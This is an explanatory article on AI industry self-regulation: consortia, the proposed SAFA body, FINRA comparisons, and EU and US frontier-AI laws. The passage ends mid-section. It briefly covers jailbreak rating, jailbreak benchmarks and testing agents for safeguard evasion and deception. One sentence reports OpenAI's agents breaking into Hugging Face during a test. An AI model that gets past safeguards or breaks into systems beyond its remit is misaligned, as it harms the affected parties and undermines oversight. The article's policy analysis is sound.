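# Industry self-regulation and consortium standards for frontier and open-weight AI models

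## What industry self-regulation is and which AI bodies practise it

Industry self-regulation means that companies in the same trade write rules for their own conduct and, in its fuller forms, check one another and punish breaches. It can operate with or without a government supervisor. US stockbrokers have had such a system for decades, under a private body, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that oversees brokers and investment firms. AI developers started later and have less developed systems. The Partnership on AI, an early consortium of companies and civil society groups, was founded in 2016, and four leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. As of early December 2026, neither body could fine a developer or stop a release.

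### The terms

Much of the argument is about which models the rules should cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. Legislators have defined the term by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds only the European one.

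The Frontier Model Forum defines frontier models by performance instead. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad to include more organisations with something to contribute. A model that falls under both compute thresholds could also meet the definition.

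An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download, run and modify. For a model to be open-source, the developer must also release the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that permits free use. Openness matters for rule-making mainly because a company that serves a closed model from its own computers can change or withdraw it after release, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

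The rules vary in strength. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Six companies signed one, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House in September 2026. Ten AI companies and six governments backed another, the Paris call for AI safety and security, in November 2026. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call, and it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

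A standard is a written requirement or test that a group of organisations has agreed on. It is more exact than a promise, but it is only advice unless a contract, a membership rule or a statute makes it binding on a company.

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules and enforces them on its members, and the industry usually funds it. FINRA is the usual example, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on it (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In co-regulation, the law sets the duty and an industry code supplies the detail. For example, a statute might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and let the code specify which tests count.

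### The five jobs

Any arrangement meant to change what developers do involves five tasks, whatever its legal form. For example, the aim might be for developers to quickly fix dangerous jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards).

1. Somebody writes the rule: say, that a developer must close any jailbreak that unlocks serious hacking help within thirty days.
2. Developers adopt it, by contract, by joining a body that requires it, or because a law tells them to.
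3. Somebody tests models against it, which takes a scoring method, skilled staff and computers to run the model on.
4. An auditor examines the company as well as the model. Did the fix go out in thirty days? Did anyone sit on a report?
5. Somebody imposes a cost on a developer that failed, such as a fine, a published finding, or exclusion from something the developer needs.

The jobs get harder as the list goes on. A few staff and some borrowed experts can write a rule. Testing requires expensive computing, auditing requires access to a company's secrets, and sanctions require members willing to give someone else power over them. This helps explain why most AI consortia do only the first job, or the first and a loose version of the second.

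### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*), they promised to work on technical evaluations and benchmarks and to create a public library of solutions to support industry standards. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). xAI and Mistral are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer.

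To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, run safety reviews that can delay or suspend a deployment, and support outside research. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, lists these entry conditions but describes no later check that members still meet them and no procedure for suspending or expelling those that do not.

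The Frontier Model Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations, though it has a policy against lobbying. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, most of whom hold policy or public-affairs posts at their companies.

It is a small organisation. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, though its members include several of the richest companies in the world. That pays for meetings and papers but would not go far towards testing models. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-backed testing body in July 2026, he wrote that its funding "would need to be substantial" to attract technical talent and pay for computing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and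 Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces documents. Its *Publications* lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and the end of July 2026, on subjects from measuring training compute to the security of AI agents. Eight of the eighteen briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title, and these words describe the briefs' status fairly well. The briefs record what member firms do or are coming to agree on. For instance, a May 2025 brief reports an emerging consensus on the point at which a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, but a member could use a different threshold without breaking any rule.

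The newest publication, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, goes further towards a usable standard. It presents a common method for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, how easily attackers can use them and how easily attackers can find them. The scores combine into a tier, so two companies assessing the same jailbreak should agree on its urgency. This is unproven, and the Forum plans to test whether different assessors give similar ratings. Version 1.0 is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Executives from five of the Forum's six members endorsed it in the announcement, but nobody from Meta did, though this may not be significant.

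The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool of research money from the four founders and several philanthropic donors. It took over the fund after the first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Forum thus has a part in the third job by helping to pay for tests that others use.

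The Frontier Model Forum's firmest achievement on adoption is a March 2025 agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, set out in *FMF Information Sharing*. All six members have signed it, but Meserole describes it as voluntary. The Forum does not audit its members, and it publishes no penalty for ignoring its guidance.

### Four other bodies

The Partnership on AI has the broadest membership and the widest remit. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes it as a non-profit that brings companies, researchers and civil society groups together to publish studies and recommendations. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the partnership added 13 partners and a European steering committee during the reporting year. AI safety is one of several programmes, alongside labour and enterprise AI. In October 2026, the partnership announced eight new partners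 in mental health and a new line of work on psychological well-being.

Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open development. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were all missing, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* remarked. By April 2026 the AI Alliance counted more than 200 organisations in 29 countries. Its main effort this year is Project Tapestry, a plan for countries and companies to build advanced models together without giving up control of their own, and it finished the first milestone on 1 September, according to the AI Alliance's *Blogs*. So it builds technology at least as much as it writes guidance. It also lobbies, which the Forum does not: the AI Alliance tells members that their dues fund policy and advocacy work and that the lobbying share is not tax-deductible. (The Open Secure AI Alliance,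 which Nvidia announced in July 2026, is a different body.)

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, does the third job by building benchmarks and testing models against them. In its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, all 39 models tested scored worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test, which shows that their safety ratings in normal use overstated their resistance to attack. A developer whose model scores poorly faces no consequence beyond possible embarrassment.

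The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works on protecting AI systems from attack and deploying them safely. OASIS Open, an established standards consortium, hosts it. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the founding members, and the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reported that Meta became a sponsor in February 2026. *CoSAI Year 2 The Future of Agentic Security* lists research papers from the same year on the identity of AI agents and on threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. In May, the coalition joined the US standards agency NIST and several security groups in MOSAIC, which aims to provide clear and consistent guidance, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI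 Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). The need for MOSAIC suggests that many bodies now issue such guidance.

### Why firms regulate themselves

Companies in an industry share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test in July 2026, the alarm was about AI agents in general and not only OpenAI's. Each developer therefore has some reason to care how carefully its rivals behave. But joining an industry body can improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct, and the least careful company gains the most from that. A person who had worked with the Forum raised a related doubt about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution. The news site The Information reported the comment, and 李 (2026) relays it in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.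 This is one anonymous opinion at second hand, but the concern can be assessed without knowing who raised it.

Critics first suspect that an industry regulates itself to forestall law. An industry with a working code can argue that a statute is unnecessary, and the code only has to be good enough to reduce the pressure for one. The events of 2026 only partly fit this explanation. According to the same account, the White House had considered a public-private regulator until the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. It then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If that is right, the three companies were partly filling a gap that other companies had helped create. Whatever they build could still become the reason not to legislate later.

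Another reason for self-regulation is developers' knowledge. They see their models, and the attacks on them, before anyone else does, and a legislature could hardly have written the jailbreak framework. This seems the best of the four reasons, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes want, because knowing how to measure a risk does not entitle anyone to decide how much of it the public should bear. The companies also control what outsiders learn. A Forum brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. There are good reasons for secrecy about biological weapons, but the sorting reflects the views of the firms whose models are being tested.

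Commercial advantage is the hardest motive to separate from the others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that members were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one against the provider's terms. Distillation is a security threat, as Meserole argues, because the copy acquires the capabilities without the safeguards. It also takes business from the members, and an outsider cannot easily tell which concern determines the Forum's priorities.

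Shared rules can also hurt smaller rivals if only large companies can afford to follow them. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts the need for guardrails, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". His complaint is about bodies in which a few competitors set terms for the rest. It is hard to dismiss as hostility to common rules, because Cohere helped found the Coalition for Secure AI and signed the Paris call.

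The table gives the position as of early December 2026, with membership figures from the latest dated source for each body.

| Body | Who belongs | What it issues | Can it sanction anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (June 2026) | Issue briefs, technical reports, a jailbreak rating method, research grants | No published penalty or expulsion rule |
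| Partnership on AI | Companies, researchers, civil society groups | Studies, recommendations, industry guidelines | No; its guidance is advisory |
| AI Alliance | More than 200 organisations in 29 countries (April 2026) | Open software and models, advocacy | No; it sets no binding safety rules |
| MLCommons | Companies and researchers | Benchmarks and test results | No; a poor score carries no penalty |
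| Coalition for Secure AI | Developers, cloud and security companies | Security guidance, research papers, tools | No; its guidance is advisory |

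## Choosing who supervises the industry body

None of the existing consortia can force a developer to do anything, so anyone planning a stronger one has to decide where its authority will come from and who can overrule it. There are roughly three options. The companies can run the body themselves without outside supervision. They can run it under a government agency that approves its rules and hears appeals, which is how the United States regulates stockbrokers. Or the government can regulate developers through its own agency, as the United States does with aircraft. In June and July 2026, the head of Anthropic argued for a version of direct government regulation, and the head of Google DeepMind argued for a version of an industry body under a government agency. By September, their companies and OpenAI were reportedly planning to run a body together without outside supervision.

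### What speaks for each arrangement

The main argument for a purely private body is speed. Companies can sign a contract in weeks without waiting for Congress, and the body can pay market salaries and change its tests whenever new models make them outdated. A private body also keeps some distance from politics. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) treats the episode as a reason to create an agency by statute, arguing that improvised presidential action is less transparent and less stable than law. A company might instead prefer a supervisor that no president controls.

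A private body governs only the companies that join, and only while they remain members. If its rules are too lax, nobody outside it has the power to correct them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

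A public supervisor supplies that correction while the industry still provides the money and expertise. This arrangement probably requires legislation, and it works only if the supervisor knows enough to disagree with the industry body. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Industry insiders doubt that it has the expertise and funding to examine the most complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*. A supervisor in that position might well approve whatever rules the industry sent it.

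A public agency can oversee every developer, can stop a release if Congress gives it the power, and answers to legislators and courts. Amodei argues for an agency in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs and that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. Agencies also end up depending on companies' knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing aircraft on its behalf, which investigators criticised after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. But an agency can at least take back work it has delegated, as the FAA partly did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

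Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules in their own favour, is a risk under all three arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

### How FINRA works

FINRA, the model for the middle option, is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Its powers are easiest to see by following one firm that wants to sell shares to the American public.

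The firm first registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets. It must then join FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bars brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. (There is a narrow exemption for firms that trade only on exchanges they belong to.) FINRA reviews the applicant's finances, business plan and staff, and can reject the application.

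Once the firm is admitted, FINRA charges it according to its revenue and staff numbers, and adds a small fee on trades. FINRA receives no taxpayer money. It sets the fees itself, but the Act requires them to be reasonable and fairly divided, and FINRA must file any change with the SEC.

The firm must also follow FINRA's rules. FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board adopts it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the text, takes public comments and decides whether the rule fits the purposes of the Act. Some changes, including most fee changes, take effect on filing, and the SEC then has sixty days to suspend them. The SEC can also amend a FINRA rule on its own initiative. The Act sets out all these steps and bans rules that burden competition unnecessarily.

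FINRA's examiners go through each member firm's accounts and messages and question its staff every few years, or more often if the firm looks risky. The Act requires FINRA to enforce the rules on its members, but the power to demand documents and testimony comes from a FINRA rule that the SEC approved. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas. Firms cooperate because they can be expelled for refusing, and an expelled firm cannot lawfully keep dealing with the public.

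If the examiners find wrongdoing, FINRA's enforcement staff can file a complaint. A panel, normally one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case and can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. The Act provides for these sanctions and entitles the firm to know and answer the charges.

The firm can appeal within FINRA to the National Adjudicatory Council under FINRA's own rules. By statute, it can then appeal to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal appeals court. The SEC also supervises FINRA itself and can remove its officers or revoke its registration.

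American courts have taken this supervision seriously. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled at a preliminary stage in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not use its fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body exercising government power must remain subordinate to a public one. Congress would face the same constraint if it gave an AI body the power to keep models off the market.

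### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an AI body on this pattern in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a US standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, and could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that he would ideally have it operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

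The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model passed them would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

The body would then test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also check whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or show signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that involved national security. At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions. Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps every quarter.

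Developers would start by submitting models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had proved "effective and robust", passing it would become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported the voluntary submission period as at least 30 days, but "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by submitting its model three days before launch.

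Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work. This matters because the developers would in effect be deciding whether to accept a veto over their own products, and they could keep finding faults in the tests for a long time. He also does not name the federal agency that would provide oversight, or say what would happen if a model failed during the voluntary period.

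The body's most far-reaching power, which Hassabis mentions in part of one sentence, is that it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation were serious enough. He does not say who would call for one. FINRA does nothing closely similar. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, so a slowdown would be much safer for them if a government supervisor authorized it.

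The compulsory phase would also make the body less like FINRA, on which it is modeled. FINRA licenses firms and the people who work in them, but it does not generally test each product before a broker may sell it. Requiring every frontier model to pass a test before release is closer to aircraft certification.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had openly made the comparison with aircraft in June. He wants the law to require outside testing of every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

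Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency like the FAA or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Both men's plans therefore allow private testers, and they differ mostly over who holds the veto and how soon. Amodei gives it to the government from the start, while Hassabis's plan has no veto at first and later lets the industry-funded body's own test decide.

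Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside the essay. The framework lists developers' duties more fully, including continually disclosing test results and incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would enforce these duties with fines that depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

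The company has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill with a much narrower blocking power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private early draft under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The FAA can ground an aircraft type by emergency order without first going to a judge, as it did with the 737 MAX. The draft would therefore give the department less power than the FAA has in Amodei's comparison, presumably because the company took his worry about arbitrary decisions seriously.

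OpenAI took a third position. It published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's version cannot block a deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also argued for a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios. The forum would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

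### How the plan became SAFA

In late July a federally supervised body looked likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested on 23 July that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, unnamed people told The Information, but the order stalled. Stan relays that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, and that opposition may explain the lack of support.

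The plan for SAFA, an industry body with no supervisor, remained. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies have confirmed only a small part of this. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The Straits Times report includes no similar statement from Anthropic or Google, though Hassabis had promoted his proposal again on social media three days earlier. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator. OpenAI therefore seems to see the private body as an addition to a public one, or at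 least presents it that way.

The reported name, timetable, functions and candidates for office all come from The Information's unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated the report without adding evidence, and Stan's outlet says it has not verified the story. The retellings also differ. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. 李, in a fuller account, describes Krishnan as one of several people under discussion, along with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and says the working group had not yet contacted some of them.

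On that account, SAFA would have four functions:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditors and audit organisations.

All four are useful, and a private evaluator authorised under Amodei's scheme would also need most of them. But the list includes no power to stop a release or impose a penalty. Stan also notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been stated.

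The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members think its resources may not keep up with the growing complexity of frontier models, and they would add further tests. Nobody has said whose result would count if SAFA and CAISI disagreed about a model. Without a law giving either body priority, a developer could cite the more favourable result.

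Who would join SAFA is also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and 李 relays that Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round. Meta may not want to join anyway. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should answer for its own products.

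As of early December 2026, SAFA is most safely described as a plan. According to one report in early October, it had formally launched, but no announcement from the three companies and no stronger report appears to support that. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that people had suggested. A day later, US officials met six companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed dates with them, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control. The arrangements reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* include no role for SAFA. This suggests that no working body was supervising anyone, though it doesn't rule out that the companies had quietly set up a legal entity.

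### Which of FINRA's powers SAFA would lack

Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that bills in Congress that would require independent audits and evaluations before release had not become law by late November. If SAFA starts on the reported timetable, it will therefore almost certainly do so without a statute, and its authority will come from whatever contracts its members sign. The table compares SAFA's position with FINRA's.

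| Power | Where FINRA gets it | What SAFA could have by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Statute | No equivalent; companies join and leave as they choose |
| Fees | Statute sets the terms, FINRA sets the amounts | Dues, for as long as a company stays |
| Approval of rules | Statute gives the SEC the decision | Approval by its own board or members |
| Examinations | Statutory duty to enforce, plus a rule that the SEC approved | Whatever inspection rights each member grants |
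| Discipline | Statute | Agreed penalties, published findings, expulsion |
| Appeal | FINRA's rules for the first stage, then statute | An internal panel or private arbitration |
| Supervision of the body itself | Statute | None, unless the members invite it |

An industry body can obtain several of FINRA's powers by contract. Companies can agree to pay dues, open their records and accept fines, and courts will often enforce those agreements. But no contract can make membership compulsory, and most of FINRA's other powers depend on that requirement.

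Suppose SAFA's testers conclude, two weeks before a launch, that a member's new model gives serious help to people planning cyberattacks, and SAFA tells the company to wait. A broker in a similar dispute with FINRA has to comply or appeal, because leaving FINRA means leaving the business. The AI company can resign from SAFA and release the model on schedule. This would hurt its reputation somewhat and perhaps lose it customers, but it could still sell the model.

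The small number of members makes the problem worse. FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 firms and lose little of its fee income. If three founders split SAFA's costs equally, the departure of one would take away a third of the budget and much of the body's claim to represent the industry. Everyone involved would know this when writing the rules, so they would probably set standards that each founder already expects to meet, and the threat to leave would never have to come up. Three companies that are frightened of their own models might do better than these incentives predict, but I would not design the body on that assumption.

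FINRA's history gives somewhat more support to starting with voluntary membership. Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered under that law the following year. Membership did not become compulsory for nearly all brokers who dealt with the public until 1983. So a voluntary phase can last for decades and still lead to a compulsory one, much as Hassabis hopes. But SAFA would lack two advantages that the law gave the association. The 1938 act allowed members to deny non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made it expensive to stay outside, and the SEC supervised the association from the beginning.

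Some of FINRA's safeguards against its own industry would be easy to copy. FINRA's by-laws require people from outside the industry to outnumber industry representatives on its board, while the Act requires much less. Without anyone's permission, SAFA's founders could adopt the same rule, publish draft standards for comment, let an outside panel hear appeals, and commit in the charter to accept a federal supervisor if Congress ever appoints one.

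## Fitting industry standards into law

If a statute gives an industry rule some legal effect, the rule can apply to companies that never agreed to it. Legislators do not have to copy the rule into the statute, which helps because a test for AI models may be out of date within months.

### Five legal routes

Take the earlier example of a thirty-day deadline for closing dangerous jailbreaks. A legislature could give it force in at least five ways:

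- A regulator can recognise a code of practice. The law imposes a general duty to reduce serious risks, and the regulator accepts the code as one way of meeting it. A company that fixes jailbreaks in thirty days can point to the code, while one that takes forty has to explain why that is good enough.
- The law can attach a presumption of conformity to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company meets the standard, the regulator has to presume that it has met the legal duty, unless there is evidence that it hasn't.
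- The law can require each company to publish its own safety framework and follow it. The company then picks the number. If it promised thirty days, a fix on day 31 is a breach, but a rival that promised ninety still has two months.
- The law can require an outside audit. The auditor checks whether the fixes went out on time, and judges whether thirty days is a sensible limit only if the law asks for that as well.
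- The law can offer a defence in court. A developer sued over a hacking attack can defend itself by showing that it met the standard. No regulator has to act, but the rule matters only if somebody is likely to sue.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act uses the first two routes. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

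The Act leaves it to a code of practice to specify how much testing is enough. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, organised the drafting, and thirteen independent experts chaired it. About a thousand companies, academics, public bodies and campaign groups could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The large developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some civil society groups criticised as privileged access. The experts finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission declared the code adequate on 1 August.

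Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by then. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral and xAI were not Forum members, so the legal duty behind the code seems to have drawn in companies that a purely private body had not.

A company that signs the code can show more easily that it complies with the law, because the Commission focuses on whether it follows the code. The Commission must also take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can give, and a signatory that follows the code badly can still be fined. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show by other adequate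 means that it meets them and can expect more requests for information.

The Act sets the duty and the code sets the procedure, but each company still proposes many of the risk thresholds. Under the code's safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, defines levels of risk, decides which levels are acceptable and sends the document to the AI Office. The AI Office can challenge the thresholds, but it needs the expertise to do so.

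Harmonised standards might eventually settle more of this. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, which a different part of the Act covers. Their first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covered quality management. The work has run well behind schedule, one reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems. As of late 2025, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to cover general-purpose models, so the code will probably remain the main reference for frontier developers for some time.

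Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The US executive order of June 2026

American federal policy has so far relied on developers voluntarily giving the government access to their models. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework for testing new models. MeriTalk reports that developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Like Hassabis's later proposal, this sets a maximum period but no minimum. The order states that the framework does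 not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Industry standards play little part in this arrangement. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process that would determine which models are covered. As in Hassabis's plan, secrecy guards against developers tuning their models to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

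It is also doubtful that the access was fully voluntary in practice, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would probably have considered that month's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### The state laws

California chose the third route with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

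SB 53 gives industry bodies a small role. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which could include a Frontier Model Forum brief. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and could presumably explain that it makes little use of the brief. It can also loosen its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, a company that keeps missing a 30-day limit set in its own framework could change that limit to 90 days for future cases.

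Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a third frontier AI law, SB 315.

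California's SB 813 began as an attempt at the fifth route. In its early 2025 form, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have proposed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, and a developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This design gives companies a reason to seek certification without requiring it, but it also makes lax certifiers attractive, because their certificates give developers the same protection as those from strict certifiers. Legislators later amended the bill, so the final text may not offer this defence.

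### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the two had published in June. The duties increase with the size of the developer:

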